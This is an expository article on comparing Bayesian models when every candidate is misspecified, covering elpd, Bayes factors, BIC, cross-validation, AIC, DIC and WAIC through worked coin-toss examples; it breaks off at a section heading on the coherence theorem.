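# Comparing Bayesian Models by Prediction When None of Them Is True

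## What it means to compare models that are all wrong

Bayesian model comparison ranks, selects or combines probability models for the same data. Its best-known criterion, the Bayes factor, is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the whole data set. Cross-validation scores each model on observations left out of the fitting. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) scores each model on the data used to fit it and subtracts a penalty. Some of the usual arguments for these criteria assume that one of the candidate models generated the data.

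A model is misspecified when no values of its parameters reproduce the process that generated the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, says that the models in Bayesian analyses are almost always misspecified. More data reduce the influence of a poor prior, but they generally do not remove the mismatch between the model and that process.

### Two forecasts of a storm

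Suppose a forecaster wants to predict a tropical storm's highest wind speed from its lowest air pressure. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, discusses a formula for this:

wind = α (1010 − pressure)ⁿ + error

The forecaster has to estimate α and the exponent n from the data. The formula rests on idealised assumptions that no real storm could satisfy, so we know it is false before seeing any data. Suppose a rival model uses the same formula with n fixed at 1, which gives a straight line and is no truer. The forecaster can still ask which model will predict the next storm better, even though it is pointless to ask which is correct.

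A Bayesian analysis of either model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter values before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability (or density) that each parameter value gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one, and the result is the posterior. To forecast, the analyst averages the model's predictions over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

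p(ỹ | y, M) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ, M) p(θ | y, M) dθ

Here y is the observed data, ỹ a new observation, θ the parameters and M the model. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, prefer to judge models by this distribution because forecasts can eventually be checked against future observations, while parameters are never observed.

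### The log score, elpd and KL divergence

The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability or density it gave to what then happened, and higher scores are better. Suppose a forecaster only needs to know whether the wind will pass a danger threshold. Model A gives this a probability of 50% and model B gives it 90%. If the wind passes the threshold, A scores log 0.5 = −0.69 and B scores −0.11. If it does not, A still scores −0.69 and B scores −2.30.

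A score is proper if a forecaster who believes P gets the best expected score by announcing P, and strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) describes honesty as the best policy in this case. The log score is strictly proper. It is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred. According to Vehtari and Ojanen, it is the only score with both properties, apart from rescaled or shifted versions. A drawback of locality is that the score for an event falls without limit as the probability given to it approaches zero, so one surprising observation can outweigh many ordinary ones.

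A single storm says little about a model. The quantity of interest is the average log score over new data from the true source, whose density is written p_t. This is the expected log predictive density, or elpd, which Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, defines as

elpd(M) = ∫ log p(ỹ | y, M) p_t(ỹ) dỹ

(leaving out, for simplicity, any dependence of new data on old). The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log score lost by predicting with the model instead of the true distribution:

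KL(p_t ‖ M) = ∫ p_t(ỹ) log [ p_t(ỹ) / p(ỹ | y, M) ] dỹ = ∫ p_t(ỹ) log p_t(ỹ) dỹ − elpd(M)

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so ranking models from highest to lowest elpd is the same as ranking their predictive distributions from lowest to highest KL divergence. If the true chance of passing the threshold is 60%, then A has an elpd of −0.693, B has −0.984, and the true distribution has −0.673. The KL divergences are therefore 0.020 for A and 0.311 for B. The difference between the models is 0.291 on either scale.

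In real problems nobody knows that first term, which is minus the entropy of the source. Comparing log scores can therefore estimate which model is nearer to the truth, and by how much, but not how far either is from it, so a model that scores much better than the other may still be poor.

The nearest model may also not have the highest elpd. Nearness is measured at a model's best parameter values, the ones that give the smallest KL divergence from the source, whereas elpd measures how well the model predicts after being fitted to the data at hand. The storm curve contains the straight line as a special case, so its best version is at least as near to the truth. But twenty storms may give such an imprecise estimate of the exponent that the line forecasts better. In *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, Clarke and Yao (2023) note that this can happen even when the list contains the true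 model. In a small sample, a simple predictor can beat the true model because its bias adds less error than the true model's variance.

### Closed, complete and open

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, distinguished three views an analyst can take of a list of models.

- **M-closed:** one candidate generated the data and the analyst does not know which. Vehtari and Ojanen offer a computer simulation as an example and find it hard to think of others.
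- **M-complete** (or M-completed): no candidate is true, but the analyst can state a full belief model outside the list. Someone may trust a large, flexible model and still want a small one whose inputs cost less to measure.
- **M-open:** no candidate is true, and the analyst can state no such belief model. The storm forecaster is in this position if neither formula nor anything else at hand seems a fair account of how winds behave.

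The method depends on which view the analyst takes. With a belief model, the analyst can compute each candidate's expected score by averaging over the belief model's predictions. Yao warns that this can introduce a bias that nobody can check, since there is little reason to think the belief model is true either. Without a belief model, the analyst has to use the observed data in place of the source, which is the idea behind cross-validation. Kelter (2020), in *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting*, accordingly places posterior model probabilities under M-closed, and cross-validation and information criteria under M-open.

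Authors disagree on where M-complete ends and M-open begins. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) call a problem M-open if the analyst cannot write down the true model, even if only for lack of time or expertise. In *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, Le and Clarke (2016) reserve the term for problems in which no true model can even be conceived, so the two classes never overlap. Clarke and Yao's example of an open problem in roughly this sense is the works of Shakespeare read as a sequence of letters, because no analysis of them would produce a 155th sonnet.

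The disagreement affects how real cases are classified. Clarke and Yao discuss a contest in which 787 men submitted valid guesses at the weight of an ox. They class it as M-complete because each man had a model in his head that is inaccessible to the analyst. Under the 2017 definition, which Yao also helped to write, that inaccessibility would make it M-open. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) applies the M-open label to a simulation whose true parameter values are known but missing from the nine candidates, though it says M-complete would also fit.

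Elpd and KL divergence require that a source p_t exists, though nobody has to be able to write it down. If there is no stable source, as in Le and Clarke's strict M-open case, elpd is undefined and models can be compared only on their record of past forecasts. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) observes that large-sample arguments must assume a data-generating process. They therefore work in the M-complete setting, as Le and Clarke define it, even when the method was meant for lists of models that don't include a true one.

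### What a posterior means when the model is wrong

If every parameter value is false, it is unclear what the posterior is a distribution over. Michael Goldstein wrote in 1981 that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". Vassend argues from the axioms of probability that a hypothesis known to be false must have probability zero. The storm forecaster should then assign probability zero to every value of α and n, and would have nothing to update.

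The posterior's behavior is easier to describe than its meaning. For independent observations, the posterior odds between two parameter values equal the prior odds multiplied by the exponential of the summed differences in log score. Over n observations, that sum is roughly n times the difference between the two values' KL divergences from the source, so even a small difference becomes decisive as data accumulate. A difference of 0.01 per observation turns even prior odds into posterior odds of about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 observations. The posterior therefore concentrates on the parameter value closest to the source, whether or not that value is true.

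Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set. Summaries often omit that this set may contain several points and that the posterior need not settle down within it. Suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. The two values are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads over tails is only one standard deviation, yet it produces odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of 60%. Later tosses can reverse the odds to favour 40%. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the convergence result to models with infinitely many parameters and gave conditions that determine the speed of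 convergence.

That the posterior finds the nearest value does not yet show that anyone should update this way. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, supply an argument that needs no true model. They take the prior to express beliefs about which parameter value is nearest to the source, and they treat the choice of a new distribution ν over parameter values as a decision. The best ν minimises

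(expected loss on the data under ν) + KL(ν ‖ prior)

so it stays close to both the data and the prior. They require that updating on two observations in turn give the same answer as updating on both together, and prove that the distance from the prior must then be the KL divergence. The solution is a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). When the loss is minus the log likelihood, this is exactly Bayes' rule.

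Vassend objects that the prior and the likelihood do not match. The prior now concerns statements of the form "θ is the nearest value", while the likelihood comes from θ itself, and a statement about nearness does not predict any data. The objection is strong against anyone who still reads the update as ordinary conditioning on evidence, but much weaker against the argument from loss, which never conditions on such a statement. Vassend's remedy is to keep the probability on θ but reinterpret it as the probability that θ is closest to the truth among the values considered. *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), a reply, argues that the intuition is basically correct but the technical details need repair.

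Under the loss argument, as Jewson states, the posterior is valid only for those who accept that the quantity being minimised is a good measure of a belief. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the posterior has the right width. For example, if measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, but the model fixes it at 1 and estimates only the mean, the nearest parameter value is still the true mean. With a flat prior, however, the 95% interval is half as wide as it should be, and over repeated samples it contains the true mean only about 67% of the time, at any sample size. Jewson reviews remedies, including raising the likelihood to a power below one so that the data count for less.

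### Four requirements for a criterion

A criterion for comparing models that are all wrong should therefore meet four requirements.

1. It estimates a quantity that makes sense without a true model. Elpd does, provided there is a source. The probability that a candidate is true does not: Vehtari and Ojanen show that picking the most probable model is optimal when the only reward is for naming the true one, and if the truth is not on the list every choice earns nothing. The same number could still be useful for some other reason, which would need its own argument.

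2. It finds the nearest model given enough data. This is a modest demand, and sometimes not quite what an analyst wants. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) points out that standard criteria settle on the nearest model even when a much simpler one is nearly as good, and proposes looking for the simplest model within a stated tolerance.

3. It states its uncertainty honestly with limited data. Log scores vary from storm to storm, so a lead over a few dozen storms may be luck. The coin shows how badly this can go wrong, with odds of 10¹⁷ between two equally bad answers.

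4. It can be computed reliably. Outside simple cases the posterior predictive distribution is an integral with no closed form, and exact leave-one-out cross-validation needs a fresh posterior for every observation, as Kelter notes. Analysts mostly rely on approximations, and an approximation can fail even where the criterion behind it is sound.

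## The criteria and what each one computes

The usual criteria estimate one of two quantities. The Bayes factor and BIC are based on the probability of the whole data set under a model and its prior. Cross-validation, AIC, DIC and WAIC estimate elpd, the fitted model's expected log score on new data.

All the criteria can be computed on one small example. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads. The fixed model sets the chance of heads at 1/2 and has nothing to estimate. The uniform-prior model treats the chance of heads, θ, as unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Both models assume that the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is constant, so both are wrong if the tosser's technique changes along the way. The calculations are the same whether or not it changes.

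### Marginal likelihood, Bayes factor and posterior probability

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The fixed model gives the observed sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. For the uniform-prior model the integral is

∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! 3! / 11! = 1/1320

At its best value, θ = 0.7, this model gives the sequence a probability of about 1/450, well above the fixed model's. But the marginal likelihood averages over the whole prior, including values such as θ = 0.1 that fit very badly, and these lower the average to 1/1320. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises flexibility without an explicit penalty term.

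The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, 1320/1024 = 1.29 in favour of the fixed model. Harold Jeffreys developed it in the 1930s as a measure of the evidence for a scientific theory. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds:

p(M₀ | y) / p(M₁ | y) = [p(y | M₀) / p(y | M₁)] × [p(M₀) / p(M₁)]

With equal prior odds, the fixed model has a posterior probability of 1.29/2.29 = 56%. That figure assumes that one of the two models is true, and it depends on which models are compared. If the analyst adds a third model that fixes θ at 0.7 and gives all three equal prior probability, the original fixed model's posterior probability falls to 25%, while the Bayes factor between the original two stays at 1.29.

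The marginal likelihood depends heavily on the prior. Vehtari and Ojanen explain why by writing it as a product of forecasts, p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) and so on, in which the first forecast depends on the prior alone and the next few on very little data. If the analyst replaces the uniform prior with one proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, the marginal likelihood falls from 1/1320 to about 1/1833, and the Bayes factor rises from 1.29 to 1.79.

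An improper prior, one whose total probability is infinite, leaves the marginal likelihood undefined even if the posterior is usable. For example, after seven heads and three tails, the prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) gives a proper posterior with mean 0.7, but the Bayes factor is undefined.

### BIC

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, looked for the Bayesian solution to choosing among models of different dimensions and kept only the leading terms of its large-sample expansion. The result is the Bayesian information criterion:

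BIC = −2 log p(y | θ̂) + k log n

Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability), k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Lower values are better. Dividing by −2 gives an approximation to the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | θ̂) − (k/2) log n

The log n comes from averaging over the prior. As data accumulate, each parameter's range of well-fitting values narrows in proportion to 1/√n. The share of the prior inside that range shrinks at the same rate, which subtracts ½ log n per parameter on the log scale.

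For the uniform-prior model, the log likelihood at θ̂ = 0.7 is 7 log 0.7 + 3 log 0.3 = −6.11, and the penalty is ½ log 10 = 1.15. The total is −7.26, compared with an exact log marginal likelihood of −7.19. The fixed model has no free parameters, so its value is −10 log 2 = −6.93. BIC therefore implies a Bayes factor of 1.39, while the exact value is 1.29. Because the formula does not include the prior, BIC would still give −7.26 under the alternative prior above, for which the exact log marginal likelihood is −7.51. Schwarz presented this independence from the prior as an advantage, since it makes the criterion valid in large samples beyond the Bayesian context. It also means that BIC can only approximate the Bayes factor for any particular prior.

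The approximation requires a regular model. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix (which measures how sharply the data can distinguish nearby parameter values) is always positive definite. Neural networks and mixture models are generally singular, meaning not regular. Watanabe proposed WBIC for singular models. It averages the log likelihood over a modified posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. WBIC has the same asymptotic expansion as the marginal likelihood, apart from the sign convention, even if the model is singular and does not contain the true distribution. It can be inaccurate in small samples. For the ten tosses, it gives −6.99 on the scale used here.

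Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, call BIC "a misleading name" and set it aside because it is not meant to estimate predictive accuracy. They note that a complicated model can predict well and still have a poor BIC.

### Leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation

To estimate elpd without new data, cross-validation withholds some of the old data. Vehtari and Ojanen cite Stone (1974) and Geisser (1975) for early accounts of the method, and Geisser and Eddy (1979) for its Bayesian form. In Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation, or LOO, the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the log score for the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation:

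LOO = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ), where p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) = ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) p(θ | y₋ᵢ) dθ

and y₋ᵢ means all the data except yᵢ. Because it is a sum, LOO estimates the expected log score for n new observations, or n times the elpd of a single one.

With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of heads after h heads in m tosses is (h + 1)/(m + 2). If the analyst leaves out a head, six heads and three tails remain, and the model gives the missing head a probability of 7/11. If the analyst leaves out a tail, seven heads and two tails remain, and the missing tail gets 3/11. The total is

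LOO = 7 log(7/11) + 3 log(3/11) = −3.16 − 3.90 = −7.06

The fixed model gives every toss 1/2 whatever the others show, so its LOO is −6.93. It leads by 0.13.

Vehtari and Bockting (2026) note in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* that each LOO term is also a ratio of two marginal likelihoods, p(y)/p(y₋ᵢ). For a left-out head, this is (1/1320)/(1/840) = 7/11, as before. The prior therefore still matters, but each forecast also uses the other nine tosses, so switching to the alternative prior, which lowered the log marginal likelihood by 0.33, lowers LOO by only 0.11, to −7.17. Even the improper prior gives a finite LOO of −7.35.

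LOO tends to slightly underestimate how well the model predicts, because each forecast is based on n − 1 observations, while the model in use will be fitted to all n. Gelman and colleagues describe a correction, which they say analysts rarely use because it is usually small. For the uniform-prior model it adds 0.04.

Exact LOO can be slow. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, fitted a model of radon levels in 919 Minnesota houses in 93 seconds, but refitting it once per house took more than 20 hours. Analysts therefore often approximate LOO from a single fit by reweighting posterior draws (PSIS), or turn to K-fold cross-validation. This divides the data into K groups, often ten, and leaves out one group at a time:

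K-fold = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎)

where y₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎ is the data without the group that contains yᵢ. It needs only K fits, but each fit uses less data, and the result depends on how the analyst forms the groups. The coin shows how much this can matter. Suppose the analyst divides the ten tosses into five pairs. If the three tails fall in different pairs, the uniform-prior model scores −6.73 and beats the fixed model. If two tails share a pair, it scores −7.84 and loses clearly. A random division produces the first result two times in three. With more data the effect is smaller, and repeating the procedure with different divisions reduces it further.

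All forms of cross-validation also require a decision about what counts as one observation. Suppose the tosser had recorded only the total, seven heads out of ten. The Bayes factor would still be 1.29, because both marginal likelihoods would be multiplied by 120, the number of orders in which seven heads can occur. But LOO would leave out the only observation and predict it from the prior alone. The fixed model's lead under LOO would become 0.25, the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Vehtari and colleagues consider it awkward that these measures may depend on which data happen to be available.

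### The standard error of the LOO difference

The fixed model's lead of 0.13 comes from ten tosses, and another ten could easily reverse it. To estimate this uncertainty, the analyst takes the difference between models A and B at each observation:

dᵢ = log p_A(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) − log p_B(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

The LOO difference is the sum of the dᵢ. If they were independent, the variance of the sum would be n times the variance of one of them, which leads to the formula that Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, give:

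SE = √[ n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² ]

where d̄ is the average of the dᵢ. For the coin, with the fixed model as A, each head contributes log(1/2) − log(7/11) = −0.241 and each tail log(1/2) − log(3/11) = 0.606. The steps are then:

- sum of differences: 7 × (−0.241) + 3 × 0.606 = 0.13, with an average of 0.013
- sum of squared deviations: 7 × 0.254² + 3 × 0.593² = 1.508
- standard error: √(10/9 × 1.508) = 1.29

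(The Bayes factor is also 1.29 by coincidence.) The standard error is ten times the lead. If the analyst treats the uncertainty as normal, the probability that the fixed model predicts better is about 54%. This is close to the posterior probability of 56%, but it concerns which model will predict better and doesn't require either model to be true.

The large standard error is reasonable. After these ten tosses, the uniform-prior model predicts heads with probability 2/3, and the fixed model will do better on future tosses if the real chance of heads is below about 58.5%. Seven heads in ten tosses are consistent with a chance that low. If the real chance is 55%, for instance, the fixed model has the higher elpd even though it is false and the uniform-prior model includes the true chance.

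Differences at individual observations can also show where one model's lead comes from. Vehtari and colleagues compared two models of whether households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells would want to switch to a neighbour's well. Using the logarithm of the arsenic level instead of the level itself improved LOO by 16.4, with a standard error of 4.4. Most of the improvement came from 10 to 15 households that had high arsenic levels but did not switch, which the original model predicted poorly.

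The formula is only approximate because each observation helps to predict all the others, so the dᵢ are not independent. Sivula and colleagues point out that no estimator of this variance is unbiased in general and that the usual standard error is often too small. A few extreme differences can also make the normal approximation poor.

### AIC, DIC and WAIC

Information criteria avoid refitting. Their penalty estimates how much scoring a model on the data used to fit it inflates its score. After all ten tosses, the posterior mean of θ is 2/3, so the uniform-prior model gives each head probability 2/3 and each tail 1/3. Its score on those same tosses is 7 log(2/3) + 3 log(1/3) = −6.13, which is 0.93 above its LOO score. Without a penalty, it would appear to beat the fixed model easily.

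**AIC**, which Akaike introduced in 1973, scores the maximum likelihood estimate and subtracts the number of parameters:

AIC score = log p(y | θ̂) − k

For the uniform-prior model this is −6.11 − 1 = −7.11. AIC ignores the prior and the rest of the posterior. It estimates the expected log score of a plug-in forecast, which treats θ̂ as the true value. The penalty k is also wrong for hierarchical models and informative priors, because both restrict how freely the parameters can adapt to the data. According to Vehtari and Ojanen, the derivation assumes that the model at its best parameter values approximates the source well. Takeuchi proposed a more general penalty in 1976 for models that approximate it less well, but analysts seldom use it because the estimates are unstable.

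**DIC**, the deviance information criterion, dates from a 2002 paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues. It replaces θ̂ with the posterior mean θ̄, and k with an effective number of parameters computed from the posterior:

DIC score = log p(y | θ̄) − p_DIC, where p_DIC = 2 [ log p(y | θ̄) − E_post log p(y | θ) ]

E_post is an average over the posterior. For the coin, log p(y | θ̄) is −6.13 and the average log likelihood is −6.55. The penalty is therefore 0.83 and the score −6.96. DIC uses the posterior to set the penalty but scores a plug-in forecast, so the result depends on how the analyst parameterizes the model. If the parameter is the log odds of heads instead of the chance of heads, with the prior converted to match, the score becomes −6.98, although the model and its predictions have not changed. The effective number of parameters can be negative when the posterior mean lies far from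 the posterior's peak.

**WAIC** uses the whole posterior in both parts. Watanabe developed it in papers from 2009 and 2010, including *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), which proves that its difference from LOO vanishes as data accumulate, under stated conditions. In the form most analysts now use, the score is

WAIC score = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y) − Σᵢ var_post[ log p(yᵢ | θ) ]

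The first sum is the log score of the posterior predictive distribution on the observed data. The second adds up, over the observations, how much the log likelihood varies across the posterior. If it varies a lot, the data have not settled the parameter, and fitting it to those same data has probably raised the score. For the coin, both variances have exact formulas:

- for a head, var(log θ) = 1/8² + 1/9² + 1/10² + 1/11² = 0.0462
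- for a tail, var(log(1 − θ)) = 1/4² + 1/5² + … + 1/11² = 0.1969

The penalty is 7 × 0.0462 + 3 × 0.1969 = 0.91, and the score is −6.13 − 0.91 = −7.05, very close to the LOO score of −7.06. Gelman and colleagues also describe a penalty based on means instead of variances, but they recommend the variance version because it tends to be closer to LOO. It is also closer in the coin example, where the penalty based on means is 0.83 and gives a score of −6.96.

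For a single toss, the plug-in forecast at the posterior mean and the posterior predictive forecast are the same, so the coin example doesn't show the main difference between DIC and WAIC. The difference appears with n normally distributed measurements, a known standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior on the mean. The plug-in forecast then has a variance of 1, while the posterior predictive forecast has a variance of 1 + 1/n because it includes the uncertainty about the mean. Gelman and colleagues prefer WAIC partly because Bayesian analysts forecast with the posterior predictive distribution, which WAIC evaluates and AIC and DIC do not.

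The effective number of parameters can depend on the data as well as the model. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, the only restriction on the mean of normal measurements is that it must be positive. If the estimate is far above zero, the restriction has no effect and the model has about one effective parameter. If the estimate is close to zero, the restriction supplies about half the information and the model has about half an effective parameter.

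Published values come on different scales. AIC, DIC and WAIC usually appear multiplied by −2, while Watanabe's original WAIC is an average loss per observation. The same WAIC score of −7.05 can therefore appear as 14.10 or as 0.705, and on both of those scales lower is better. On the log-score scale, where higher is better, the results for the ten tosses are:

| Criterion | Fixed model | Uniform-prior model | Lead of the fixed model |
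|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −6.93 | −7.19 | 0.25 |
| BIC ÷ (−2) | −6.93 | −7.26 | 0.33 |
| LOO | −6.93 | −7.06 | 0.13 |
| AIC score | −6.93 | −7.11 | 0.18 |
| DIC score | −6.93 | −6.96 | 0.03 |
| WAIC score | −6.93 | −7.05 | 0.12 |

The criteria all give the same ranking, but a lead of 0.25 in log marginal likelihood and a lead of 0.13 in LOO estimate different quantities. The standard derivations of AIC and DIC assume that a true source exists and that the candidate model contains it or comes close to it.

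| Criterion | Target | Use of the prior | Does the standard derivation assume a true candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | Ratio of the probabilities of the whole data set under two models | Averages the likelihood over it | Not to compute the ratio; yes to read it as evidence for the true model |
| Posterior model probability | Probability that a candidate is the true one | As above, plus a prior probability for each model | Yes |
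| BIC | Log marginal likelihood, in large samples | None | Not for the approximation, which needs a regular model; yes for posterior probabilities based on it |
| LOO | Expected log score on n new observations | Through the posterior given the other n − 1 observations | No |
| K-fold | The same, after fitting to less data | Through the posterior given the other groups | No |
| AIC | Expected log score of a forecast from the maximum likelihood estimate | None | Yes, or one close to the truth |
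| DIC | Expected log score of a forecast from the posterior mean | Through the posterior mean and the penalty | Yes |
| WAIC | Expected log score on n new observations | Through the whole posterior | No, under technical conditions |

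## Theorems about Bayes factors when every model is wrong

Calculating posterior model probabilities requires assuming that one of the candidate models is true, but calculating the marginal likelihoods they are based on does not. A marginal likelihood also measures how well a model, starting from its prior, would have predicted the data one observation at a time, and a false model can predict well or badly. Theorems describe how the Bayes factor between two false models behaves as data accumulate.

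### The marginal likelihood as a record of forecasts

On the log scale, the product of forecasts described earlier becomes a sum of log scores:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = log p(y₁ | M) + log p(y₂ | y₁, M) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

The log Bayes factor is the difference between two models' total scores. Suppose the storm forecaster had used both wind formulas from the first storm onwards and updated them after every storm. A log Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the straight line would mean that the line's forecasts had scored 3 more in total than the other formula's. Philip Dawid named this kind of assessment "prequential", short for "predictive sequential", in 1984. It doesn't require a true candidate or even a stable source, because it describes only forecasts of data that have already arrived.

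Many data sets have no natural order. If a model is exchangeable, meaning that it gives the same probability to the data in any order, the total is the same for every order, although the individual terms change. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, use this fact to connect the marginal likelihood to cross-validation. Three observations are enough to show how. They can arrive in six orders, and each order gives one way to write the same total:

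- log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)
- log p(y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁, y₃)
- log p(y₂) + log p(y₁ | y₂) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)
- log p(y₂) + log p(y₃ | y₂) + log p(y₁ | y₂, y₃)
- log p(y₃) + log p(y₁ | y₃) + log p(y₂ | y₁, y₃)
- log p(y₃) + log p(y₂ | y₃) + log p(y₁ | y₂, y₃)

Since the six lines are equal, their average is also log p(y₁, y₂, y₃). The average can be taken column by column:

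- The first column gives ⅓ [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + log p(y₃)]. Every observation is forecast from the prior alone, which is leave-three-out cross-validation.
- The second column gives one sixth of the sum of log p(yᵢ | yⱼ) over all six ordered pairs. Every forecast uses one observation and leaves out two.
- In the third column each term appears twice, which gives ⅓ [log p(y₁ | y₂, y₃) + log p(y₂ | y₁, y₃) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)]. This is LOO divided by three.

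The log marginal likelihood of three coin tosses is the sum of three averages. These are the model's log predictive probabilities for one toss given none, one or two of the others, averaged over every choice of tosses. If the coin gives two heads and a tail, the averages for the uniform-prior model are −0.693, −0.868 and −0.924. Their sum is −2.485, the logarithm of the model's marginal likelihood of 1/12.

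The same argument works for any number of observations. If S(p) is the average log score per left-out observation, over every way of leaving out p of them, then

log p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, derived the same identity and concluded that the marginal likelihood is preferable to any single cross-validation score because it tests a model on subsets of every size. This is an advantage if forecasts matter at every stage, but someone who already has n observations and wants to forecast the next one cares mainly about S(1), which LOO multiplies by n. The other terms measure how the model performed with less data.

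### Early forecasts and the prior

The marginal likelihood depends on the prior mainly through S(n) and the terms just before it, which come from forecasts made with little or no data. All terms count equally in the total, and Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of them come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the available data.

Fong and Holmes's main example is a regression with 100 observations from a straight line with an intercept of 1, a slope of 0.5 and normal errors of known variance 1. The candidates are polynomials of degree 0 (a constant), 1 (the true form) and 2. The intercept always has the same vague prior. The other coefficients have normal priors with mean zero, whose variance they vary. They compare the log marginal likelihood with a cumulative cross-validation score that includes only forecasts based on at least ten observations and is rescaled to be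 comparable.

| Criterion | Prior variance | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| | 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| | 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| Cumulative cross-validation | 0.1 | −153.80 | −150.39 | −150.94 |
| | 1 | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| | 10,000 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

On the same data, the Bayes factor favours the straight line over the constant by about 13 to 1 when the prior variance is 1, but favours the constant by about 7 to 1 when the prior variance is 10,000. Cumulative cross-validation ranks the straight line first in every row.

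The change is this large because raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide. The first forecasts that depend on the slope spread their probability over a range about 100 times as wide, so the density at the observed values falls by a factor of about 100, which lowers the log density by about log 100 = 4.6. Once a few observations have fixed the slope, the width of the prior hardly affects later forecasts. The straight line has one such coefficient and loses 4.55, while the quadratic has two and loses 9.13. A still wider prior would increase these losses without limit, which is why very diffuse priors make the Bayes factor favor the simplest model whatever the data. Mattei (2019) discusses this as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*.

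The true degree is on the list in this example, so misspecification does not cause the failure. But the calculation does not depend on the straight line being true. Making the prior 100 times as wide would lower the log marginal likelihood of a false model with a useful extra coefficient by the same 4.6.

Fong and Holmes found a smaller reversal in real data. They modelled 332 cases from the Pima Indian diabetes benchmark, with and without a variable that summarises family history. Under one prior, including the variable raised the log marginal likelihood by 1.07. When they made the prior variance ten times as large, including it lowered the log marginal likelihood by 0.05. The posterior for the variable's coefficient looked the same under both priors and lay clearly away from zero. The cumulative cross-validation score was higher with the variable under both priors, by 1.50 and 1.36.

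Leaving out the early forecasts has drawbacks. The analyst must choose how much data to train on, and Fong and Holmes offer several defaults because no single choice suits every problem. The score also requires a posterior for each training set, unless the analyst can reuse draws between them. The average over splits can also be unstable. For example, if half of a long series of binary observations are 0s and half are 1s, some splits put nearly all the 0s in the training set. The fitted model then gives 0 a probability near one and scores terribly on the held-out 1s. Fong and Holmes suggest using a median or a trimmed mean, which is more stable.

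Not everyone regards dependence on the prior as a fault. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood correctly measures how probable the data were under the prior. Their example is the orbit of Mercury. General relativity allowed only a narrow range of orbits, and the observed one fell within it, while rival explanations could have accommodated many others. A scientist comparing the theories as they stood before the data wants to penalise that flexibility. This defence works when the prior is part of the hypothesis, but not when an analyst chose a prior variance of 10,000 only to avoid committing to a value.

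### What the coherence theorem proves

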